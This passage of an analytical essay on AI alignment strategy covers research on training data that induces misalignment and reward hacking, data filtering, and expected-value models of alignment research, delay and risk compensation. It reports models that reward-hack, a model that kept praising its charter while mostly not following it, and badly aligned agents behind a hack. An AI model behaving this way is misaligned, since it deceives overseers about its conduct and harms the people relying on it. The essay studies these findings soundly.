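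The evidence is mixed on whether a general statement can affect a model as much as a worked example. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists an earlier study whose title is its finding, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (reward hacking is cheating to get a high score). But Baines and colleagues found that the model was less likely to apply a rule later when they replaced worked examples of the rule with descriptions of dispatchers following it. If the same is true of bad behaviour, an essay arguing that AI will deceive people should do less harm than a story that shows an AI deceiving them.

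Real essays also make up a much smaller share of training data than the synthetic documents did. One public dataset contains about 43,000 posts from LessWrong, a forum where much of the pessimistic writing appears. If the posts average 3,000 tokens, they total about 129 million tokens, or 0.026% of a 500-billion-token collection, while the synthetic documents' share was about forty times as large. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, which is closer to what large companies use, the posts' share would be about 0.0013%. Most of the posts also don't argue that alignment is impossible.

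As a rough estimate, if each token of text about AI in Tice and colleagues' data contributed equally to the 14-point gap between the ordinary and filtered models, the whole forum would account for about 0.04 points. Essays about treacherous AI probably matter more than a typical document that the filter caught, but even with fifty times the weight, they would account for only 2 points, and post-training would reduce that.

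This estimate could be too low if developers repeat good essays late in training, when documents have more effect. Half a billion tokens of misaligned examples at the end of training raised the rate to 74%, while eleven times as many spread throughout raised it only to 51%. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether a fixed number of documents is enough regardless of the collection's size, as seems to be true of some deliberate attacks on training data.

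None of these experiments was a direct test. A direct test would add a realistic amount of real papers arguing that alignment is impossible to one model's training data, add equally technical but optimistic papers to another's, and give both models the post-training that companies use.

### Filtering, adding examples and keeping quiet

Filtering training data crudely removes a lot of harmless text. Tice and colleagues' keywords caught a news story about a military ethics meeting and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. Filtering also added little once the data included favourable examples. The misalignment rate after post-training was 9% with favourable examples alone and 7% with both. Removing all writing about AI risk would also make models less able to help with alignment research, which developers might want them to do. The case is stronger for removing only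 a few kinds of document, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

Tice and colleagues paid only about $500 for roughly a billion tokens of favourable examples, and their models' average score on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the team later trained each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, even the one trained on the favourable examples. Such examples can therefore supplement good post-training but not replace it. Developers also need to test what a model does as well as what it says, since Baines and colleagues' model kept praising the charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

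Pessimists could also write less, or keep their writing away from AI companies. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* thinks websites discussing misalignment have a responsibility to block the programs that collect training data, but admits that no method is foolproof. People could still read the sites. Another commenter expects people to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel", blaming any danger from AI on those who warn about it.

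The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, defends publishing scenarios like it. The group thinks that pretraining is not the main influence on a model's alignment and that one more story adds almost nothing to thousands of existing ones. If experiments prove this wrong, it argues, AI companies could remove such stories from their training data, which would be far easier than persuading everyone in the world to stop discussing alignment. The group has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound, because people can still read an essay online after a company removes it from its training data.

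Withholding an impossibility proof would make any mistake in it harder to find, just as keeping a forecast private would, and nobody could act on the proof if it were correct. Turner's post itself added to the text about AIs turning bad, but Tice and colleagues say it was one of the writings that got them interested in running their experiment.

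## Which outcomes to compare

Whether alignment research is worth doing depends on how good each possible outcome would be, as well as how likely it is. Most arguments for the research compare a world with aligned advanced AI to a world with unaligned advanced AI. That is the right comparison if somebody will build advanced AI regardless. If people might delay building it or decide not to build it, the comparison should include that outcome too.

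### Delay is under discussion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. By September 2026 he had decided that developers should slow down, though not stop training models. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face hack convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could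 greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). President Trump did not agree and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto. The article also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

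Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that a year or two won't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,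 makes the more basic objection that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

"Delay" could therefore mean eighteen months of slower progress or several decades without superintelligence. Politics may prevent both, but a probability of zero is hard to defend when the heads of two leading companies are asking for some form of delay.

### A calculation with three outcomes

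If aligned advanced AI has a value of 1, unaligned advanced AI a value of 0 and delay a value of 0.8, the expected value is b × s + (1 − b) × 0.8, where b is the chance that developers build advanced AI soon and s is the chance that alignment succeeds if they do.

With b at 50% and s at 20% (all these numbers are invented), this comes to 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. Suppose a research programme raises s to 25%. If developers are no more willing to build than before, the expected value rises to 0.525. But good news about alignment may make them more willing. If b rises to 60%, the expected value falls to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.47. Although the research has made AI safer, it has lowered the expected value by moving some probability from an outcome worth 0.8 to a gamble worth 0.25. An increase in b of more than about 4.5 percentage points is enough for the programme to do net harm.

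When b is 100%, delay no longer affects the expected value, which equals s. The programme is then worth 0.05, twice as much as before, and it can't do harm by encouraging people to build, since they were certain to build anyway. Someone who compares only aligned and unaligned AI is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that b is 100%.

A low chance of success is a strong reason not to build superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to abandon alignment research. In the example, building is worth 0.2 and delay 0.8, so developers who shared these values would wait until s passed 80%. Research, however, helps in the cases where somebody builds anyway, so as long as b stays fixed, a five-point rise in s is worth 0.025 whether s starts at 2%, 20% or 70%. (Five points may be harder to gain from 2% than from 20%, but that is a separate question about how research shifts the odds.) A person can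 therefore campaign against building superintelligence and also do alignment research without contradicting herself.

The formula also shows how far the campaign would have to lower b to match the research programme. When s is 20%, lowering b by one point is worth 0.006, so the campaign would need to lower it by a little over four points. When s is 2%, it would need about three points, so pessimism favours prevention, but not by a large factor.

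Delay isn't a final outcome, so its value of 0.8 depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, with a 70% chance of success, and a 50% chance that they never build it, an outcome worth 0.9. Delay is then worth 0.35 + 0.45, or 0.80. If alignment research made no progress during the delay and the later chance of success was still 20%, delay would be worth only 0.55. Amodei says the question about a pause was always what people would do with the extra time. In this example, the research accounts for nearly a third of the value of waiting.

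Delaying AI is also worth more to some people than to others. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, alignment research is clearly good both for someone who wants to preserve the human species and for someone who mainly cares about people alive today, but slowing AI down is far less valuable to the second person. About 60 million people die each year, and AI might have saved some of them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

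### How safety work can make developers bolder

The rise in b from 50% to 60% is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out most of the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) models a single AI lab to work out how large the effect could be.

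In the model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work and the lab then chooses a level of capability, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so doubling the safety work lets the lab double its capability at the same risk. The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and any other outcome at C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. Its expected value is e^(−C/S) × (C + k). Raising C increases this as long as the proportional gain in benefits, 1/(C + k), is larger than the proportional loss in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, 1/S. So the lab chooses C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The table gives the results for k = 1.

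| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78% if the lab kept its capability the same. Instead the lab triples its capability, and the chance falls to 47%. By its own standards the lab is right to do this, because its expected value rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in growing carrots that makes them cheaper. A shopper who buys both carrots and potatoes then buys more carrots, and may buy fewer potatoes. Likewise, the lab chooses more capability and accepts a lower chance of survival.

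If the lab saw life without AI as just as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), the chance of survival would be 37% however much safety work anyone did. More safety work would always raise the chance of survival only if the lab thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

These results are extreme because the model puts no limit on the benefits of capability. If the benefits stop growing at C = 3, a lab that has reached that level has nothing to gain by going further, so doubling safety work from 4 to 8 raises the chance of survival from 47% to 69%. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers have little to gain from a reckless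 pilot. Heroin is still at the early stage, where danger keeps most people away. Trammell expects that if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually kill more people than alcohol does, because so many more people would take it.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how much people are holding back out of fear. Trammell didn't think AI developers were holding back much in 2024, and he doesn't claim to know how strong compensation is in AI. He also notes that studies usually find that safety measures do some good, partly because users take time to adjust. But he expects compensation to grow if developers later face systems that offer enormous benefits at great risk.

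Pacing could bring that about sooner. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would hold back until outside evaluators confirmed that their models were aligned and safeguarded, so each advance in safety would be a reason to speed up. Amodei may intend this, and it is reasonable if the evaluators are strict enough. A fixed legal limit on capability would be more robust, because labs couldn't exceed it when safety methods improved.

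Developers who valued delay at 0.8 and knew that the chance of success was 25% wouldn't build at all. Those who would build must value delay less or believe the odds are better, and mistaken beliefs can do more damage than compensation. Suppose the lab in the table thinks its system is as safe as twice the safety work would make it. With two units of safety work, it then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. Research that corrected this mistake would do more good than any amount of ordinary safety work shown in the table.

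A commenter on Trammell's post argues that much technical safety research already has this effect, because it helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are and so makes the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead alone. In the three-outcome calculation, such research could be valuable even if it left s at 20%. Lowering b from 50% to 45% would add 0.03, slightly more than the original programme adds when nobody reacts to it.

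Trammell also suggests favouring safety work that helps most with the moderately capable systems developers are about to release anyway. Work that mainly makes a much more powerful system safe enough to try is riskier, because developers might otherwise not have tried it.

### What an unaligned AI would be worth

Giving unaligned AI a value of 0 treats it as no better than extinction, but an AI that takes over might keep people alive or do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. Christiano examined the second possibility in a 2018 essay. He calls an unaligned AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor is worth more than 0.9.

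Christiano doubts that people should be happy with whatever AI they happen to build. Those who would be happy tend to think of AI as humanity's child, but he thinks it could just as well resemble a corporation. He finds it far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies would do anything of value. He also warns against confusing whether an AI deserves kindness with whether it should be in charge.

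Christiano's most detailed example of a good successor is a civilisation evolved in a computer simulation. People would test whether its members would make the same generous offer to others, and hand over control if they passed. Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build AI, but he uses it to show that at least some unaligned AIs might be acceptable to a person who believes in treating aliens as she would want them to treat her.

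When he made himself guess, Christiano estimated that unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing at alignment. He thought further reflection might move this to 0% or above 90%. At 25%, the research programme from the earlier example is worth 0.019 instead of 0.025, and delay is still better than building (0.8 against 0.4). At 90%, the programme is worth 0.0025, and building is better than delay (0.92 against 0.8). Building becomes the better option if unaligned AI recovers more than 75% of the lost value.

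Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and don't mind whether humans or machines enjoy it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* finds no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones, or to create less consciousness. It tentatively concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for total utilitarians.

Being unsure whether a value is positive or negative doesn't make it zero, though. Christiano has two reasons to expect aligned AI to do better. If an unaligned AI creates conscious beings only as a by-product of pursuing other goals, the result probably won't contain much of value, because nobody is aiming for it. Aligned AI also keeps the choice open. People who control it can study the question for a century and then hand over to a successor if they still want to, but they couldn't take control back from an unaligned AI.

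### Failures that come close

Some failures might be worse than extinction. An AI with no interest in people would have little reason to keep them alive and suffering, but an AI with almost the right goals might. An AI whose only goal was to preserve the human species could keep people alive in terrible conditions. It might instead store them unconscious in sealed containers, which would be more efficient because miserable people sometimes try to kill themselves. An AI that cared about humans but not about other minds might run huge numbers of digital workers that feel pain, if pain proved useful for guiding their behaviour. The worst case might be an AI with a perfect description of human values and a sign error that made it pursue the opposite of those values.

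This is a problem for alignment research because partial progress might turn ordinary failures into near misses. Suppose that building the AI has a 20% chance of success, a 1% chance of a near miss and a 79% chance of ordinary failure, and that research changes these to 25%, 2% and 73%. If we value ordinary failure at 0 and success at 1, the research does good overall only if a near miss is better than −5. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness might value a near miss far below −5.

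The argument has several weak points. Nobody has shown that research makes near misses more likely. An AI whose values are slightly wrong might also be almost as good as a fully aligned one. For example, if it permanently followed a fixed set of moral rules, people would lose the chance to improve the rules but could still have most of what they care about. And an AI that is indifferent to wellbeing could still cause suffering, because it would have no reason to avoid creating workers in pain.

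Research can also make near misses rarer. An AI that follows instructions and lets people correct it doesn't depend on a complete description of human values, so a small mistake in describing them is less likely to be disastrous. The risk of near misses is therefore a better reason to choose alignment projects carefully than to avoid alignment research altogether.

### How good success would be

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks that even if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future will probably be much worse than it could have been. He puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, counting permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. But he expects the future, if humanity survives, to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. He and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure in two other essays in the *Better Futures* series, arguing that a truly good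 future is a narrow target and that later generations are unlikely to find it by default.

If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and the surviving future is worth exactly 10% of the best possible one, removing every risk to survival would add 20 points to the chance of a future worth 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 0.1 to 1, with the chance of survival still at 80%. That is a gain of 0.72, 36 times as large. Raising the future's value from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

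The factor of 36 depends on MacAskill's optimism about survival. If the chance of survival were 20%, the same calculation would give a factor of 2.25, and at 10% the two gains would be equal. So someone very pessimistic about alignment can agree with MacAskill about the quality of the future and still consider survival a problem of similar size.

If the value of success falls to 0.1 and the value of delay falls from 0.8 to 0.08, every expected value in the example shrinks tenfold, so the choice between building and delay stays the same. The choice can change only if the speed of development affects how good the future is. Amodei hopes that slower progress would give society time to decide how to use AI. MacAskill hopes for *viatopia*, his term for a condition in which existential risk is very low and people with many different moral views can steer towards the best futures without committing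 to one in advance. If a slower route raised the value of success from 0.1 to 0.2, an 11% chance of success by that route would be better than a 20% chance by the fast one.

Alignment doesn't guarantee a good future either, since an AI that reliably does what its users intend would be as useful to a dictator as to anyone else. MacAskill therefore wants people to work on preventing extreme concentrations of power, and on giving AI good values of its own as well as a willingness to accept correction. He also points out that a world which barely avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures in which research prevents a catastrophe may be worse than average. But he is unsure how much anyone can do now to improve the long-run future, and considers this the strongest objection to his view.

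### Whether the danger ends

Survival is worth less if another catastrophe is likely to follow. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to argue that people who think existential risk is high have less reason than they usually suppose to make reducing it their top priority. Harris, who summarises the paper, traces its basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

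In the model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. If people survive this century, they get v now and a chance at all the centuries after it. The expected value is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² and so on, or v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this one is worth 5v, five times the value of a single century.

Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving is worth v/r, so the benefit is f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only the value of one century, which is a great deal but not astronomically more than anything else people could do.

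A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. Its value is 0.01 × v/r, which is half the value of a century when r is 2%, a twentieth when r is 20% and a fiftieth when r is 50%. Thorstad finds that the conclusion changes only modestly if each century is better than the last, because high risk also makes people less likely to reach the better centuries. Eliminating all future risk would be worth far more, but he thinks it very unlikely that anything people do today could keep risk extremely low for millions of years.

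The value of a one-point reduction this century falls only because the risk in later centuries is high too. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards, surviving this one is worth 10,000 centuries, and a one-point reduction is worth 100 centuries instead of a twentieth of a century. Defenders of existential risk reduction usually reply to Thorstad with a version of this argument, called the *time of perils*. But if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries at 20% each, people would probably not survive it, and the same reduction would be worth about 13 centuries.

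Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some people expect humanity's wisdom to catch up with its power, but he thinks nobody has made a precise and convincing argument for this. Others expect humanity to settle other planets, which wouldn't protect it from misaligned AI. The argument he takes most seriously is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) has the most developed version. In its main example, the risk at any moment is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves, and β is larger than α. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if people use it to the full. But suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles while people consume the same amount as before, so that x halves. The change in A multiplies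 the risk by 2 and the change in x multiplies it by ¼, so the risk halves. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they choose more safety. The risk can therefore rise for a while and then fall towards zero.

According to Harris, Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the cause of the risk, when the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology, and that real governments may not choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new version answers these objections. It still assumes that people can gain a lot of safety by giving up relatively little consumption. Many pessimists about alignment would deny this, unless the sacrifice includes not building superintelligence.

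Alignment offers a more direct reason to expect lower risk, because an aligned superintelligence could help people prevent wars, plagues and the construction of dangerous AIs. One commenter on Harris's summary says this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, and complains that Thorstad mentions it only in a footnote. Another commenter, who considers the idea unproven, first defended Thorstad's choice because the idea would need a long argument of its own, but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote. If the idea is correct, alignment research has an advantage over work on most other dangers, because success would also reduce risk in later centuries. The advantage would be smaller if the AI simply obeyed its owners, who could still use it to fight one another.

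A continuing danger also makes delay less attractive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the risk depends only on the level of technology, stopping forever at any level that carries some risk eventually leads to certain catastrophe. Passing through the dangerous levels quickly is then safer. But this applies to speeding up or slowing down all technology at once, and they note that people can often delay one technology while developing others. Slowing AI while alignment research continues is an example of such a delay.

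They also consider risks that come from trying something new. In Russian roulette, for example, pulling the trigger sooner rather than later doesn't reduce the risk, but putting the gun down does. The risk of building the first superintelligence looks more like this than like the risk of living at a dangerous level of technology.

A funder can estimate how much would be lost by delaying AI. If all other dangers together carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the future's expected value by about 1%. Leaving aside the people who would die waiting for AI's benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 20% to above 20.2%. A hundred-year delay would have to raise it to above about 22%.

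## The value of extra research when success is unlikely

The marginal value of extra research is the change it makes to the chance of success, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. In the last section's example, we assumed that the research programme raised the chance of success from 20% to 25%, but a real funder has to estimate that change.

This calculation doesn't include the starting chance of success. Anyone who argues that more research is pointless because success is unlikely must also assume that effort raises a low chance less than a high one, which is true in only some models of research.

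### Problems of unknown difficulty

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows, such as nuclear fusion and Goldbach's conjecture. In the model, each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. People get nothing until their total work reaches D, and then they have the whole solution.

When people can't estimate D to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading their belief evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 100 to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. If x is the least work that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance of success by the time people have done z is

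ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose alignment would take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working full-time for a year, and that the total needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four factors of ten in that range. The chance of success is then 25% by 1,000 researcher-years, 50% by 10,000 and 75% by 100,000. Every doubling of the research done adds ln 2/ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 200 to 400 researcher-years, when success still looks unlikely, therefore adds as much as going from 200,000 to 400,000 and takes a thousandth of the work.

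By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, people are uncertain enough about a problem's difficulty to use the model if they assign no more than about 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. The example passes because it assigns 25% to each factor of ten. A funder who was fairly sure that a solution would take between 50,000 and 100,000 researcher-years would fail the test. For that funder, doubling a field's total from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years would achieve almost nothing if the work then stopped.

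Now suppose that researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years without success. If they would have recognised a solution, the difficulty must be between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Doubling the effort then has a 15% chance of success (ln 2/ln 100). That is twice the chance from the first doubling, because the failure has ruled out the easier half of the range. But this doubling takes another 10,000 researcher-years, while the first took only 100.

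The 15% figure depends on the upper limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no limit. After z units of work without success, the next unit has a chance of about α/z of succeeding, where α is smaller for harder problems. Setting α at about 0.22 matches the example at 10,000 researcher-years. Each further doubling of total work then has a 14% chance of success if all earlier work has failed.

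### Doubt about whether there is a solution

Both versions assume the problem is solvable. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt answered that people should estimate the value of trying as if the problem were solvable, then multiply that value by the chance, p, that it is.

A pessimist about alignment might start with a probability p of 10% that the problem is solvable. Imagine 1,000 problems that look like alignment, of which 100 are solvable. Spending 10,000 researcher-years on each would solve half of those 100, leaving 950 unsolved problems, 50 of them solvable. So if that much work on alignment has failed, p falls to 50/950, or 5.3%. Another doubling of the work would solve 15% of the 50, or about 7.5 of the 950, so it has about a 0.8% chance of solving alignment.

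Failure is strong evidence of impossibility only if the search would probably have found a solution if one existed. Another commenter imagined an engineer considering competing for a prize to design a bridge under tight restrictions. She thinks there is a 25% chance that any design is possible, and expects to lower that to below 10% if her search fails. That drop is justified only if her search would find a design more than two-thirds of the time when one existed. Alignment research hasn't been that thorough. Stephen McAleese's counts imply roughly 1,800 researcher-years of technical work from 2022 to 2025. In the example's range, that much work would have succeeded a little under a third of the time.

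The table follows the pessimist through a longer record of failure, with the last column rounded to one figure.

| Researcher-years without success | Chance the problem is solvable | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance for one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.75% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 0.77% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 0.79% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 0.81% | 1 in 9 million |

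The last column comes from the slope of the formula. If the problem is solvable and people have already spent z researcher-years on it, one more has a 1/(z × ln(y/z)) chance of solving it. When z is 10,000, that is 1/(10,000 × 4.6), or about 1 in 46,000. Multiplying by 5.3% gives about 1 in 875,000, which rounds to 1 in 900,000.

The value of doubling the research done so far barely changes from row to row. Each failure makes the problem less likely to be solvable, but it also narrows the range in which a solution could lie, and these effects almost cancel. The value of a single researcher-year falls about tenfold per row because each doubling takes ten times as many researcher-years as in the row before. In this model, the number of people who have already worked on alignment reduces the value of a newcomer's work more than their failure does.

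The 1 in 900,000 is the chance that an extra researcher-year now makes the difference between the field eventually finding a solution and stopping just short. The extra year helps by reducing the work that others have to do later. The chance that a newcomer finds the answer herself this year isn't quite the same, because people can often see that a solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt points out that spending an extra $100 on fusion today won't solve it today.

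Doubt about whether alignment is solvable reduces the value of further work much more than doubt about how difficult it is. Halving the pessimist's initial p roughly halves that value. Difficulty has a smaller effect because the estimate depends on its logarithm. If the upper limit were 100 million researcher-years instead of one million, the chance of success from the next doubling would fall only from 0.8% to 0.5%.

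### Adding to the log-odds

In a rival model, each unit of work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success. The odds are the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is 1 to 1 and a 1% chance is 1 to 99. Adding one bit doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance to 66.7% (2 to 1) but a 1% chance to only 1.98% (2 to 99).

| Chance before | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
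|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 9% | 16.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A project worth one bit therefore does 17 times as much good at 50% as at 1%. For small projects, the gain is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of success, and this is largest at even odds. (For a full bit, the best starting point is slightly lower, at about 41%.)

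Elections work in a similar way. A thousand extra votes can change the result when the candidates are nearly level, but almost never when one is a million ahead. Alignment resembles an election if success depends on the sum of many things, such as technical progress, developers' caution, the amount of warning and a good deal of luck. When the total is probably far below what is needed, one more contribution will rarely make the difference between failure and success. The pessimist's argument was missing this premise, which supports Yudkowsky's decision to work hardest when survival looked like an even chance.

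The models disagree most at low odds. In the difficulty example, before anyone knows the results, doubling the effort always adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. This is a gain of 0.4 bits if the chance is already 50%, but 3.2 bits if it is 1%. The log-odds model therefore fits a single discovery of unknown size poorly, because nothing about such a discovery makes early work less effective. It fits better when a funder is estimating the chance that the whole effort succeeds, including adoption by the developers. She still has to decide, without a formula, how many bits a project is worth.

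Some evidence from whole fields of research supports the idea that each doubling of resources brings the same gain. According to Cotton-Barratt, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while resources for science grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern. But a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which counted first-rate contributors, found this logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so doubling it would take four times as many people.

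If alignment is still a young field, newcomers may be worth more than the logarithmic model implies. But these studies count discoveries and discoverers, and a field can keep producing both without solving its main problem.

### How much the exact odds matter

Some people argue that a precise p(doom) matters little for deciding what to do. They say that even 1% would make AI the largest existential risk, and that alignment researchers would try much the same projects whether the figure was 1% or 99%.

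The log-odds model can test this if p(doom) stands in for the chance that alignment fails, which is a simplification. The value of a small project changes by less than a factor of three as p(doom) ranges from 10% to 90%. Raising p(doom) from 50% to 99% cuts that value by a factor of 25, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% cuts it by another factor of ten. So it hardly matters whether the figure is 30% or 60%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters much more, but nobody can reliably measure it.

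Cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival by nine percentage points, and so does cutting it from 99% to 90%, although only the second cut multiplies that chance by ten.

A precise estimate would be more useful to a government or company deciding whether to build advanced AI, since it might build at 1% and wait at 30%. The claim is mostly right for choosing among research projects, as long as people aren't nearly certain.

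A related argument concerns tractability, which EA Forum's *Tractability* defines as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, measures it as the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, or the chance of solving it if the solution comes all at once. He takes 10% as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved in theory are more tractable than this. For example, he expects that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. At the other extreme, a single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and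 such problems rarely remain unsolved. Kwa therefore places most problems within a hundredfold range of tractability.

If someone says that alignment is 300 times as important as another cause but 100 times less tractable, Kwa would therefore ask for strong evidence of the second number. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from his formula for tractability, p/ln(y/z), where y is the most work a solution could need and z is the work already done. Raising y from ten times z to a million times z raises ln(y/z) from 2.3 to 13.8, so for the same p, tractability falls by only a factor of six.

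By Kwa's measure, the alignment problem in the example has a tractability of 15% if it is solvable, slightly better than his baseline. The pessimist's figure of 0.8% is just outside his range, but only because she doubts the problem is solvable. Kwa allows for such exceptions, saying a problem can be highly intractable if the laws of nature rule out a solution, if returns are far from logarithmic, or if nobody has a plan for solving it. One commenter on his post notes that MIRI saw no promising approach to the core of AI risk.

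Another commenter gives the Covid vaccine as an example of returns that weren't logarithmic. Nobody could have vaccinated billions of people for $2 million, so doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference.

Commenters also disagreed about how low the chance of solving a problem by doubling the effort spent on it can reasonably be. One imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem of unknown difficulty, and argued that she would need strong evidence to put her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 3%. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if she had already tried everything she knew. Which estimate is better depends on whether she can learn new mathematics. A research field can usually learn new methods, which favours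 the higher figure.

The number also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. Stopping a chatbot from flattering its users is much more tractable than aligning a superintelligence, though the same week of work might contribute to both.

### Deadlines

Cotton-Barratt's value calculations mostly concern problems that people will keep working on until they solve them, so extra research brings the solution forward. If the world spends R a year on a problem and a solution would be worth B a year, he estimates the benefit per extra dollar as pB/(R × ln(y/z)), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time that total reaches y. For fusion, he uses $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit and a 50% chance of success within 100 times the work done so far, so each extra dollar would be worth about $22.

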